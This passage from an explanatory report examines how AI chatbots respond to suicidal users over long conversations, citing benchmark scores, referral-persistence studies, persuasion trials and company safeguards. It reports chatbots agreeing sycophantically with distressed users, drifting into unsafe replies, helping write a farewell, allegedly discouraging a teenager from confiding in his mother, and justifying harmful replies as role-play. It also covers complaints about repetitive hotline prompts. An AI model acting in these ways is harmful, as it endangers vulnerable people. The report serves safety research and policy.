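| Single messages with clear risk | 98.6% | 98.7% | 99.3% | 97.2% |
| Multi-turn conversations | 86% | 78% | – | 56% |
| Continued real conversations, suicide and self-harm | 91% | 73% | – | 36% |
| Continued real conversations, sycophancy | 10% | 16.5% | 37% | – |

Opus 4.5 and the older Opus 4.1 scored 1.4 points apart on single messages, but 55 points apart when they had to continue real conversations that had already gone wrong. Tests of single messages alone would have made the models look about equally safe.

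Comparisons between the rows are less reliable. The multi-turn test also penalizes a model for refusing too much or pushing resources on the user too hard, which may be why Opus 4.5 scored lower on it than on the supposedly harder conversations. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, infers that the multi-turn conversations ran for 15 turns, and notes that Anthropic gave overall rates rather than turn-by-turn results. The scores therefore don't show whether the failures came late.

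*Protecting the Wellbeing of Our Users* (2025), another website's summary of the post, notes that Opus 4.5's score on the continued conversations was corrected from 70% to 91% after publication. The correction is dated 3 February 2025, before the post existed, so the year should presumably be 2026. At 70%, Opus 4.5 would have been slightly worse than Sonnet 4.5 at recovering from a bad conversation, but at 91% it is much better. The note gives no reason for the change, and outsiders can't check either number because the conversations are private.

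Later models have not improved steadily. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a June 2026 report on its tests of the models, describes some regressions in replies to users who discuss suicide and self-harm. The company says that updates to the system prompt on claude.ai largely dealt with them, and that it is working on a fix in training for future models. According to their own system cards, Sonnet 5 performed about as well on user wellbeing as its predecessors, and Opus 5's results were comparable to those of Opus 4.8.

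Anthropic can update a system prompt much faster than it can retrain a model, but the update covers only its own product. Another company's app built on the same model has a different system prompt and may keep the weaker behaviour. If early instructions do lose influence over a long conversation, the update may also have the least effect late in the conversation, when a late safeguard would have to work.

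### Correcting sycophancy

In Anthropic's tests, Claude models scored lowest when they had to continue conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of these conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%.

These percentages are hard to compare with the 91% for suicide and self-harm. For the sycophancy test, Anthropic used a broad set of older conversations without selecting those with inappropriate replies, so some may have needed little correction. The ranking of the three models is more informative than their scores. Opus 4.5, which did best on suicide and self-harm, came last on the sycophancy test.

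Anthropic thinks the ranking reflects a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, and found in testing that users could sometimes find this excessive. It reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5. This explanation is plausible, but the models also differ in other ways.

In a separate test, where one Claude model acted as the user over dozens of exchanges, all three models scored 70 to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions. A model can therefore be much less sycophantic in a conversation it has handled from the start and still rarely reverse sycophancy that is already in the context.

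A company also has a commercial reason to keep its chatbot warm. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* notes that humanlike conversation attracts many users, and that their attachment to a chatbot can bring in more business. It cites a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 that described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT.

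The sycophancy scores matter for suicide because a chatbot can do harm by agreeing with a person before anyone mentions death. When the woman with the dog first writes that her family would be better off without her, her message may not trigger what the model learned about suicide. If the chatbot agrees with her, its error looks like ordinary sycophancy, and Anthropic's test suggests that Opus 4.5 is poor at reversing that.

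This may be compatible with the finding that Opus 4.5 grew firmer as Lee's delusion developed. Lee's final messages came after more than a hundred turns of obvious delusion, while most of the conversations in Anthropic's broad sample were probably much milder. Opus 4.5 may change course readily when the danger is plain but seldom otherwise. Peart and colleagues found a similar contrast between combined and dispersed cues.

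### OpenAI's claim of 95% reliability

In an October 2025 post, OpenAI wrote that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability in longer conversations" about self-harm and suicide. It tested them on a new set of long conversations based on real-world scenarios, choosing those most likely to make a model fail. OpenAI didn't say in the post how many conversations there were, how many turns they had, or what counted as reliable.

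Morrin describes the accompanying graph as a test over 40 turns. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation grew, while the October version was more stable. According to OpenAI's caption, the users were asking for instructions for self-harm or suicide. The graph therefore measures how well the model withholds dangerous information, and a model could do well on it without saying anything useful to the person.

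Judging the rest of a reply is harder. OpenAI had clinicians rate replies about mental health, emotional reliance and suicide, and they agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77% of the time. With that much disagreement, a score of 95% would depend heavily on who graded the replies.

The figure's meaning also depends on whether it counts conversations or individual replies, and OpenAI's wording allows either reading. If 95% of 40-turn conversations contained no unsafe reply, each reply was safe about 99.9% of the time. If 95% of individual replies were safe, and each was independent of the others, only about 13% of the conversations would be free of unsafe replies. The later figure of roughly 99% that Digital Trends reported is ambiguous in the same way.

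### From one reply to two hundred

If each reply in a long conversation has a 99% chance of being safe, independent of the others, the chance that 200 replies in a row are all safe is 0.99^200, or about 13%. At 99.9% per reply, it is about 82%. An improvement of less than one percentage point per reply therefore makes a fully safe conversation of this length likely rather than unlikely.

Most turns in a real conversation carry little risk, because people also ask about recipes and homework. If only 20 of the 200 turns gave the model an opportunity to do harm, a 99% chance of responding safely on each of them would give the same 82% chance of finishing the conversation without harm.

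A model reads its earlier replies before it writes the next one, so a bad reply probably affects the chance of another. Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages with clear risk, but to only 36% of the real conversations it had to continue. The real conversations may have been harder in other ways, but a gap of 61 points is difficult to explain without some influence from the earlier text. In tests with persistently adversarial users, Salmani and Lewis found that three open models' replies kept becoming less safe even as the users' messages became safer.

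The error can run in either direction, depending on where the 99% comes from. Suppose it is an average over many complete conversations, and all the unsafe replies fall in 5% of them, where one reply in five is unsafe. The average is still 99%, but 95% of conversations contain no unsafe reply, compared with 13% under the simple calculation. That calculation would greatly overstate the number of people affected. It would also greatly understate how badly they are affected, because each of them would receive about 40 unsafe replies in 200 turns rather than the predicted two.

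Now suppose that the 99% comes from a test of first messages and that the rate falls steadily to 97% by the two-hundredth turn. The chance of 200 safe replies is then below 2%, so the simple calculation is too optimistic. Companies' single-message scores could be too optimistic in the same way, because they don't measure how the model replies later in a conversation.

The more troubling possibility for a late safeguard is that unsafe replies cluster in certain conversations. A user who has already received several would then be unusually likely to receive another, so an average over all users would be a poor estimate of that user's risk.

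### What helps a model turn

Giving the model new information late in a conversation seems to help. *AI Psychosis* (2026) found that users' delusion-related language tended to increase over a conversation with a chatbot. When the researchers gave the model a score for how delusional the user's latest message was, the increase weakened or reversed across several model families. Kalinich and colleagues' repeated instructions worked similarly, by putting the relevant information close to where the model writes its reply. A score based only on the latest message would still miss cues spread across several messages.

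More time to reason made little difference in *DelusionEval*. GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm in 70.0% of replies in its default setting and in 71.1% with high reasoning. Researchers could read the reasoning of one model in the study, Qwen3.5-397B, which often justified a harmful reply by classing the conversation as creative writing, metaphor or role-play. A reasoning step can therefore produce a justification for the course the conversation has already taken. These results are a reason for caution about OpenAI's plan to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a model that reasons for longer.

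A correction also has to last. The chatbot gave Zane Shamblin a crisis number and then another farewell. Anthropic's prefilling test, as the company describes it, has the model continue a conversation from a given point, and *DelusionEval* never feeds a model's new reply back into the conversation. Neither test shows whether a model that corrects itself once will still be on the safer course ten turns later. After a correction, the model's tendency to continue a pattern might help the user, because each safe reply becomes part of the context for the next, but that remains to be tested.

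The safer models in Nicholls and colleagues' study often used the relationship that had developed in the conversation to support their intervention, and took responsibility for earlier missteps so that the change would not feel like a betrayal. An abrupt switch to a standard warning doesn't explain to the user why the chatbot sounds different. The chatbot could tell the woman with the dog that it was wrong to agree that her family would manage without her, and then ask who could be with her tonight.

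## What to say when the person declines help

Suppose the man who wants help with a farewell letter tells a chatbot that he means to die tonight. The chatbot gives him a crisis line number, and he replies that he would rather keep talking to the chatbot. Such refusals are probably common, because people tend to become less willing to seek help as their suicidal thoughts grow stronger. Some laws now require chatbots to make the first referral, but they don't specify what should happen if the user declines.

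### How 17 chatbots responded to refusals

In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, dated October 2026, Subigya Nepal, Ruth Heo, Emma Parrish and Colin Depp tested this exchange on 17 chatbots from eight companies. Each conversation followed a script with three stages:

1. The user mentioned suicide, using one of 15 opening statements that clinicians had adapted from a standard scale. Five expressed a passive wish to be dead, five expressed active thoughts of suicide, and five expressed an intention to act.
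2. The user declined each referral, with up to ten set refusals such as "I don't want to talk to anyone else". This stage ended at the first reply without a referral.
3. The user asked to change the subject and sent ten remarks about medieval history, whatever the chatbot replied.

The researchers ran each opening statement ten times on each chatbot, for a total of 2,550 conversations. Their main measure was persistence, the number of times a user can decline a crisis referral before the chatbot stops making it. Scores ran from 0 to 10.

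The chatbots started out almost identically. In 99.7% of conversations the first reply contained a referral, nearly always to a named service, and about 73% of first replies also included a question about the user's safety. After the first refusal, the chatbots behaved very differently. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest average persistence, at 0.01, and Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest, at 9.94. Eight chatbots stopped making referrals after a single refusal at least half the time, yet 27.4% of all conversations still contained a referral after the tenth refusal.

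Chatbots persisted somewhat longer, by an average of 1.26 refusals, when a user stated an intention to act than when a user expressed a passive wish to be dead. Which chatbot the user was talking to mattered far more. Stated intent had a clearer effect after the change of subject, when chatbots returned to the referral in 68.4% of conversations, compared with 40.0% after a passive wish.

Nepal and colleagues compared older and newer versions of five chatbots, and the newer version persisted less in all five. Persistence fell by about half in the two OpenAI lines and slightly in Google's Gemini Flash, which started near the maximum. The two Claude lines were already close to zero. The researchers can't tell why persistence fell. One guess is that companies were responding to complaints like one the paper mentions, that safety training makes chatbots insert crisis resources where they don't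 belong.

The table shows how eight of the chatbots responded. The first four columns give percentages of replies to refusals of help, and the last gives the percentage of conversations in which the chatbot made another referral after the change of subject.

| Chatbot | Urged outside help | Asked about safety | Advised moving away from the means | Asked what stood in the way of help | Referred again later |
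|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9% | 2.0% | 3.8% | 2.1% | 99.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 96.7% | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 97.4% | 94.8% | 2.4% | 78.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.6% | 97.0% | 64.7% | 1.0% | 82.7% |
| ChatGPT default model | 43.1% | 98.4% | 66.1% | 0.8% | 34.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 28.5% | 79.9% | 4.2% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13.0% | 90.7% | 13.6% | 3.7% | 58.7% |
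| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6% | 100.0% | 28.9% | 0.0% | 76.0% |

Measuring only whether a chatbot persists with a referral gives a misleading picture of some of these chatbots. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped the referral almost at once, but it kept asking about the user's safety and made another referral in three quarters of conversations once the user had moved on to medieval history. Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always kept making the referral but almost never asked whether the user was safe. It never repeated itself word for word in 1,491 replies to refusals, but nearly all of them made the same request.

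GPT-5.6 Sol came closest to combining the useful behaviours. It usually urged outside help, asked about safety and told the user to move away from anything they could use to harm themselves. Its successor told users to move away from such things much less often. There is better evidence for separating a person from the means of self-harm than for giving them a phone number, so this decline may matter more than the drop in persistence.

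The percentages in the table cover different lengths of conversation. They include Gemini 3.7 Flash's replies to all ten refusals, but little more than the reply to the first refusal from a chatbot that gave up at once.

### Becoming the user's only support

Chatbots that dropped the referral sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. The correlation was −0.80, where −1 would mean that the two behaviours ranked the chatbots in exactly opposite orders. In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 gave several crisis lines, which the user declined. Its next reply left them out and promised, "I'm not going anywhere", but also asked whether the user was safe.

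This is the least secure of the main findings, because it is hard to say when a warm reply becomes a claim to be someone's support. The model judge that coded the replies agreed with a human researcher on 84% of them. In a sample also given to other model judges, the main judge found this behaviour in 35.0% of replies, but Claude Opus 5 found it in only 14.5% of those it coded. The script also invited such replies, because in the second refusal the user told the chatbot it was the only one they could talk to. But the correlation was still −0.74 when the researchers used only replies to the first refusal, which came before that line.

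Of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help, 173 (2.0%) included a question about what was stopping the user from seeking it. The more persistent chatbots mostly repeated their advice and the less persistent ones withdrew it, so neither approach revealed why the user had said no.

Real people explain a refusal, soften it or change their minds, but the scripted user had no history and gave the same stock answers every time. The tests also ran in English, through the programming interface and without system prompts, so the consumer apps may behave differently.

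The study's most important limit is that it involved no real users. It measured only what the chatbots wrote, so it can't show whether a person would be more likely to accept help after one referral, five or ten. Nepal and colleagues acknowledge that the right amount of persistence is unknown.

### The dispute over repeating a referral

People who want chatbots to persist after a refusal can cite reports from people who contacted a crisis line. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (2025) describes interviews with 155 users of the US crisis line for veterans. Nearly 83% of the suicidal callers said the contact had helped stop them from killing themselves. All 155 had been referred to a suicide prevention team after making contact, and there was no comparison group, so the figure is weak evidence about callers in general. But if contact helps even a fraction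 of them, giving up after a single "no" may be a serious loss.

Ursula Whiteside argued in her Psychiatric Times interview that chatbots should direct people more firmly towards other people as their distress rises, and should repeat every time that they are machines and that human connection matters. Supporters of persistence could also cite the San Francisco letters, but the letters contained no requests, so they are better evidence for staying in touch than for repeating an instruction.

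The opposing view is that repeating a referral drives people away. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had consistently referred them to one. One person wrote that they got frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep without calling. A user on OpenAI's community forum, in a post titled *Safety Hotline Messages Triggering Harm Instead of Preventing It*, complains that automatic hotline prompts interrupt autobiographical conversations and increase distress and anger.

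The forum post is one person's complaint and doesn't show how often this happens. The survey is more informative, but its respondents had all chosen to use AI in a crisis, and most were satisfied with it. Only four described turning to it while actively suicidal. Over half had never tried a helpline and may have been unlikely to call one whatever the chatbot wrote.

If the chatbot stops making referrals, the person may not tell anyone else. Sophie Rottenberg's therapist did not know she was suicidal, though she had told her chatbot. Nepal and colleagues cite a survey in which people's intentions to seek help from chatbots for suicidal thoughts seemed largely unrelated to their intentions to seek help from other people. If so, people who confide in a chatbot won't necessarily go on to confide in a person.

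In a survey by Ajmani and colleagues, 20% of people sought professional care after the conversation and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. One described the chatbot as a bridge until they could call their therapist in the morning. Some of these people would have sought help anyway, and those who had a bad experience may not have answered the survey. Still, the results suggest that a conversation can lead to human contact even when the person doesn't call a crisis line.

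A middle course is to stop repeating the crisis line number for a while and keep asking about safety, which is roughly what the Claude models did. There is some support for this, since asking about suicide doesn't appear to give people the idea, and a user who stays in the conversation can still accept help later. But a safety question is only useful if the answer changes what the chatbot does. A user who admits to having a plan is no safer if the chatbot merely asks again how he is feeling.

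No study has compared these approaches with real users, so it is unclear how many referrals are too many. The case for changing the request is stronger than the case for repeating or dropping it. Someone who doesn't trust crisis lines has no more reason to call one the fifth time it is suggested, but he might agree to text his brother.

### What trained people do

Gatekeeper training teaches teachers, colleagues and other laypeople how to respond to someone who may be suicidal. The best-known programme is QPR (Question, Persuade, Refer). The helper asks directly about suicide, persuades the person to accept help and connects them with it. To persuade the person, the helper often has to find out what stands in the way and help to solve it. If a student fears that her parents will find out, the helper can talk through what a counsellor would tell them. A chatbot that only gives a crisis line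 number attempts the referral without the questioning or persuasion.

The 16 clinicians and advocates whom Ajmani and colleagues interviewed also suggested small steps for people who aren't ready to call anyone, such as naming the people in their lives who might be supportive or practising what to say to them. Another step was for the chatbot to ask whether the user has a place or person to go to tomorrow. These suggestions come from experience, and the researchers did not test them.

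The evidence for gatekeeper training is mixed. In 2008 Peter Wyman and colleagues reported a trial of QPR gatekeeper training that randomised 32 American schools and followed 249 staff for about a year. Training improved their knowledge and made them much more confident that they could help. It had less effect on their behaviour. Staff asked more students about suicide mainly if they already often talked with students about distress. The trial did not show that fewer students attempted suicide.

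The evidence on trained crisis-line staff is stronger. In a randomised trial that Gould and colleagues published in 2013, researchers listened to 1,507 calls to 17 US crisis centres. Callers were more likely to seem less suicidal and more hopeful by the end if their counsellor had been trained in a programme called ASIST. These improvements were associated with counsellors exploring callers' reasons for living and discussing friends or relatives they could contact. ASIST-trained counsellors did not assess risk more thoroughly than others, which is another reason to doubt that safety questions are enough by themselves.

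These callers had already chosen to speak to a person. A chatbot can ask the same questions, but a counsellor can also stay on the line until someone else arrives, and a teacher can walk a student to the school nurse. A gatekeeper's offer of help may be persuasive partly because the gatekeeper can go with the person.

### Trials of messages about barriers

Two trials have tested whether an automated message can do part of this work. The first, *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock), studied users of Koko, an app on which strangers gave each other emotional support. In 2017 the app randomly assigned new users to two groups. A classifier later identified 1,580 whose posts suggested a crisis, with human moderators reviewing the uncertain cases. Both groups saw a list of crisis services.

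The control group then went on using the app. The app asked the other group how likely they were to try the services, and only 21.8% chose "very likely". Those who said they were not likely to try them saw a menu of common reasons and could tap one to read a short reply. The most common were:

- "I just want to chat" (53.1%)
- not wanting anyone to call the police (42.5%)
- feeling that their thoughts were too intense (30.7%)
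- not trusting professionals (19.7%)
- not having a phone (13.7%)

For example, users who feared the police read that crisis lines send emergency services in less than 1% of cases. The replies were a few sentences long and treated each worry as reasonable.

The app sent follow-up questions five hours later, and 652 people (41.3%) answered them. Among those who answered, 48.9% of the intervention group said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of the control group. If everyone who didn't answer is counted as not having used one, the figures are 20.5% and 16.1%, or about one more person using a crisis service for every 23 offered the intervention.

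The effect was modest, but the intervention cost almost nothing to run. The result relies on self-reports, and people in the intervention group may have been more inclined to give the answer they thought was expected. Morris was also a co-founder of Koko. The researchers could not separate the effect of the replies from the effect of asking people how likely they were to use the services. People who read about more barriers were no more likely to seek help.

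In the same trial, 43.3% of people who had said they were not likely to use a crisis service later reported using one. All of them had seen the menu of barriers, so the figure doesn't show how many would have changed their minds without it, and those who ignored the follow-up may have behaved differently. Still, the result suggests that a refusal is a poor guide to what someone will do a few hours later.

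The trial provides much less evidence about people who are committed to a plan. Only about 100 of the 652 people had told the app that they had one, and most had never been asked. The effect was no different for those who had reported a plan, but there were too few of them to detect anything but a very large difference. People at high risk were also somewhat less likely to answer the follow-up.

The second trial, *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* by Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, tested the same idea with a more severely affected group. In 2022, the researchers recruited visitors to the website of the Dutch suicide prevention helpline who had severe suicidal thoughts and little inclination to contact the helpline. They asked all of them what held them back. Half then read a message about their own reason, with quotations from counsellors and from someone who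 had sought help. The other half read general advice.

At the end, people could press a button to leave or one to reach the helpline. Of the 772 who finished, 33.1% of those who received the tailored message chose the helpline, compared with 35.7% of the others, so the message had no detectable effect on that choice. It raised people's stated likelihood of contacting the helpline later from 2.55 to 2.78 on a five-point scale, but the helpline is anonymous, so nobody knows whether they did contact it.

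The two trials may be less contradictory than they look. In the Dutch trial, both groups had to name their barrier, while in the Koko trial only one group did. If naming the barrier is what helps, the Koko trial would show an effect and the Dutch trial would not. In ordinary use, fewer than 10% of people who take the Dutch self-test go on to the page about contacting the helpline, whereas about a third of each group in the trial pressed the button. But the trial participants had volunteered for a study, and the final page offered the helpline as one of only two choices, so the comparison only suggests that naming the barrier helps.

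The most common barrier in the Dutch trial was "I don't think that my problems are serious enough", reported by people whose answers showed severe suicidal thoughts. Jaroszewski and colleagues found a similar belief among Koko users but deliberately left it out of their menu, because they couldn't know whether a given user was wrong and telling someone that he misjudges his own danger could sound dismissive. A chatbot that has read a long conversation is better able to respond to this belief because it can mention specific things the person has told it.

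Research of this kind is still scarce. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* reviewed 24 studies of easily accessible help for suicidal people, and only three concerned messages sent to people whose online activity had suggested they were at risk. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, 2024) introduces a later tool that addresses barriers to using crisis resources as soon as someone reports suicidal thoughts. Like the Koko system, it follows fixed rules and doesn't write its own replies.

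### Whether a chatbot can dissuade someone

Asking someone to text a relative is a small request. Asking him to give up a plan to kill himself or someone else is a much larger one, though recent experiments might seem to suggest that chatbots could persuade him.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours on research. Relative to the effect of a chat about something unrelated, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points and the AI by about 13. Among people who started out opposed,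 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up in favour, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the kind of persuader.

The advantage extended from opinions to actions. In a later experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that a conversation with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition.

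The opinions measured in these experiments are weak proxies for a decision to die. Someone who changes his mind about a policy loses very little, but a suicidal person is usually trying to escape pain that will still be there after he has lost the argument. He has also just declined a discussion, which the participants had agreed to have. The researchers measured opinions straight after the conversation, but a suicidal crisis can return days later. A person planning an attack may have held a grievance for months and have good reason to hide his intentions, and nothing in the experiments resembles that.

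In the petition study, how much a conversation changed people's attitudes was uncorrelated with how much it changed what they did. A chatbot could therefore get a man to agree that his life is worth living without making him any less likely to act that night. Trying to change what he does may be more useful, since he might put the letter away without changing his mind about anything.

The AI's advantage also seems to come from writing long replies quickly, which would be of little use in a crisis. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and it sent them almost instantly. A person whose attention has narrowed to a plan probably can't take in 300 words of reasons. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had been coached against it. That is still a high standard, but a good debater isn't necessarily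 good at talking to a person in crisis.

The barrier trials are more relevant because they measured whether people sought help, but both used prewritten messages and neither measured suicidal intent. Nepal and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that nobody had tested which kind of continued conversation best supports help-seeking. Whether a chatbot can dissuade someone who has already decided to act is therefore unknown. The persuasion experiments are slightly more encouraging about small, immediate acts, but telling a sister about suicidal thoughts can feel much harder than signing a petition, which takes a few seconds and causes no embarrassment.

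### One refusal and three replies

The man with the letter has said that he means to die tonight. The chatbot has given him a crisis line number, and he has answered, "No. I don't want to talk to anyone else."

The chatbot could write: "I'm really worried about you. Please call the crisis line now. Someone is there day and night." This reminds him that human help is available, and calling might well do him good, but he has just turned down the same request. If he is afraid that someone will send the police, as many of the Koko users were, the reply doesn't address that fear. The chatbot also doesn't find out whether he is alone or what he has within reach.

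The chatbot could instead write, "That's okay. I'm here, and I'm not leaving. Tell me about tonight." He would probably prefer this, and it may keep him writing for another hour, which could help because intent can fall within hours. But the chatbot would be promising company it can't provide. After that hour, his sister would still know nothing and the means would still be in the room.

A better reply might be: "All right, I'll leave the number for now. What puts you off calling? I'm a program and can't come over, but your sister could. Would you text her, 'I'm having thoughts of suicide. Can you come and stay tonight?'" It includes a question about why he won't call, which 98% of the persistent replies left out, and it suggests someone who matters to him and what to text her. The text mentions suicide directly because most of the Innsbruck patients who were in touch with someone before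 their attempt never said they wanted to die.

Some evidence supports each part of that reply, but most of it comes from human helpers or from people in less danger than he is, and nobody has tested the whole reply. Suggesting someone to contact could also backfire. In the survey by Ajmani and colleagues, 40% had turned to a chatbot after trouble with someone close to them, so a chatbot that knew less about him should ask who he trusts before it suggests anyone. The reply doesn't bring up the means he planned to use, which can wait for the next message, because a man in his state may only manage one request at a time. If he won't text his sister, the chatbot can ask him to move whatever he planned to use out of reach while they talk, and suggest contacting her again afterwards.

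## Acting outside the reply: banners, pauses, contacts and emergency services

The man with the letter may refuse both to text his sister and to move anything out of reach. The chatbot can keep asking, but the company that runs it has other options, from a banner beside the chat to a call to the police, and some don't require his agreement. The table lists the main ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, roughly in order of force.

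| Measure | What sets it off | What the user sees | Who else learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline banner | Possible suicidal thoughts, or fiction about suicide | Helpline numbers and links | Nobody outside the company |
| Break reminder | A long session | A suggestion to pause | Nobody outside the company |
| Switch to another model | Signs of acute distress | Replies from a different model | Nobody outside the company |
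| End of the conversation | Persistent abuse or harmful requests | A chat that accepts no more messages | Nobody outside the company |
| Parental alert | Signs of acute distress in a teenager's linked account | Unclear | Reviewers, then the parents |
| Trusted Contact alert | Talk of self-harm that raises a serious concern | A warning that ChatGPT may notify the contact | Reviewers, then the contact |
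| Account ban | Use of the chatbot to plan or assist violence | Loss of the account | Reviewers |
| Police referral | Imminent and credible risk to others | Unclear | Reviewers, then the police |

The companies describe how these measures work in some detail but publish almost nothing about their results.

### Helpline banners

The website displays a banner when a separate classifier raises a flag, so the helpline number appears even if the model writing the replies has drifted into agreeing with the user. On Claude's website, the banner lets people chat with a trained person, call a helpline or look up services in their own country. Anthropic takes the listings from ThroughLine, which maintains a network of helplines and services in more than 170 countries. The banner can also appear when someone asks how to help another person in distress.

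A banner can't change the reply beside it. If the model is writing a farewell, the user has to choose between a standard notice and a personal message from something he has been talking to for hours.

It is unclear how many people use a helpline after seeing a banner. Anthropic gives no figure in its post on user wellbeing or its published protocol on suicide and self-harm. The nearest evidence is mixed. In the Koko trial, about two in five control-group participants who answered the follow-up said they had used a crisis service after seeing a list of them, but nobody in the survey by Ajmani and colleagues reported contacting a helpline.

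The companies could find out more without reading any conversations. According to its protocol, Anthropic sends users outside the United States to a version of ThroughLine's directory made for Claude, so ThroughLine could count how many people arrive there and how many then open a chat or call a service. The count would miss anyone who dialled a number by hand, and it wouldn't show whether the call helped.

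A banner shown to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, since a novelist whose scene triggered it can ignore it and keep writing. But someone who sees the same banner every time he mentions feeling low may learn to ignore it before he needs it.

### Breaks and session limits

ChatGPT shows break reminders based on the length of a session, without assessing the user's state of mind. The reminders therefore don't depend on detecting subtle signs of danger, but even an obvious sign won't trigger one.

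If ChatGPT had shown Zane Shamblin a reminder to take a break three hours into his last conversation, it would have come at about 2:35 a.m., roughly an hour and a half before the crisis number appeared. That would have been a better time to interrupt him, but the reminder would have left him alone with his plan unless it also led him to another person.

A limit on session length is stricter. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced disturbing replies late in a long conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist. Microsoft responded by capping conversations at five turns per session and 50 turns per day, and began to relax the cap within days. Morrin recounts that the company had acknowledged that longer conversations were more likely to stray from the intended tone.

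A cap prevents a model from drifting over hundreds of turns, but it also discards context that might reveal a danger. The dispersed cues in the Oxford study came five turns apart, so Microsoft's original cap would have put each in a different conversation. A chatbot with such a cap would need something like OpenAI's safety summaries to connect them, and the cap could still cut a person off during a crisis.

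### Switching to another model

OpenAI's routing system can pass a conversation with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user chose. In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models applied safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate, which is a reason to expect some benefit from the switch. But extra reasoning time made little difference in *DelusionEval*, so switching probably helps most when the second model also has better training for these conversations.

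Switching models may itself upset people. In September 2025, some users who preferred GPT-4o complained that ChatGPT was sending their emotional messages to another model without telling them. Someone who has confided in one model for weeks may feel that a stranger has taken over. They might then stop writing, which would undo any benefit from the safer reply.

### Ending the conversation

In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its models the ability to end a chat. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) explains that the company developed this mainly as a precaution in case AI models have welfare that matters morally. Claude may end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to. The user then can't send more messages in that chat but can start a new one immediately.

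Anthropic tells Claude not to end a conversation when the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Ending the conversation is therefore unavailable, by design, when a user is most committed to a dangerous act. The rule protects people only if the model detects the risk, so a model that misclassifies a suicidal man's anger as ordinary abuse could still end the chat.

There are good reasons for the rule, though most of the evidence comes from human care. Morrin notes that patients tend to do worse when psychotherapy ends early or at someone else's insistence, and that a dropped crisis call can interrupt a person's recovery from the worst of the crisis. He adds that this doesn't prove that any particular chatbot rule is harmful. A chatbot is not a therapist, and people who leave therapy early may differ from those who stay.

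The case for keeping the chat open is less clear for planned violence. If the user is getting help with an attack, every further reply could add to the danger, so the chatbot needs to refuse that help whether or not the conversation continues. If it refuses but leaves the chat open, it has more chances to learn what the user intends and to suggest someone he could talk to. But the open chat protects a potential victim only if the chatbot keeps refusing, or if someone who can intervene learns what the user has written.

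### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

Unlike the measures above, which leave the user alone with the product, an alert brings in someone who can visit, stay the night or remove the means of harm.

Parental alerts require a parent and a teenager aged at least 13 to link their accounts. If ChatGPT's system and its human reviewers detect possible acute distress, the parent receives an email, a text message, a push notification or all three. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that parents get only the information they need to help keep the teenager safe and can't read the conversations.

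A parental alert could have mattered in Adam Raine's case, because his parents allege that the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his mother. An alert would not have depended on the chatbot's advice or on his willingness to tell her. But alerts help only if they arrive, and the testers in the L.A. Times report triggered only a handful. In February 2026, OpenAI described "encouraging engagement from families" but did not say how many families had linked accounts, how many alerts had gone out or what parents had done with them.

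An alert can also put a teenager in danger at home. A girl who is suicidal because her father hits her may be worse off if he receives the alert. OpenAI's reviewers could look for signs of abuse in the conversation, but she may not have mentioned it.

Trusted Contact gives adults more control. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the person the user nominates has a week to accept the invitation, and either of them can end the arrangement at any time. When the system warns the user that it may notify the contact, it also suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. The message to the contact links to advice on how to talk about the subject.

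The user chooses the contact in advance, as in a safety plan, so he doesn't have to think of someone when his attention has narrowed. The suggested conversation starters may also help users who, like many of the Innsbruck patients, would reach out without mentioning suicide. A contact who gets the alert at least learns that self-harm came up.

OpenAI has reported no outcomes for the feature. The feature can't help someone who has nobody to nominate, and it may reach the wrong person if the user's distress began with a quarrel with the contact he had earlier nominated.

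The alert also has to arrive in time. Trusted Contact did not exist when Zane Shamblin died, but the times of his messages show how OpenAI's one-hour target for reviews would have applied to his case. If his chat had gone to reviewers by one in the morning, his parents could have had a message by two, while he was still writing. The message would probably have come after his death if the system had waited for his first goodbye, at 3:54.

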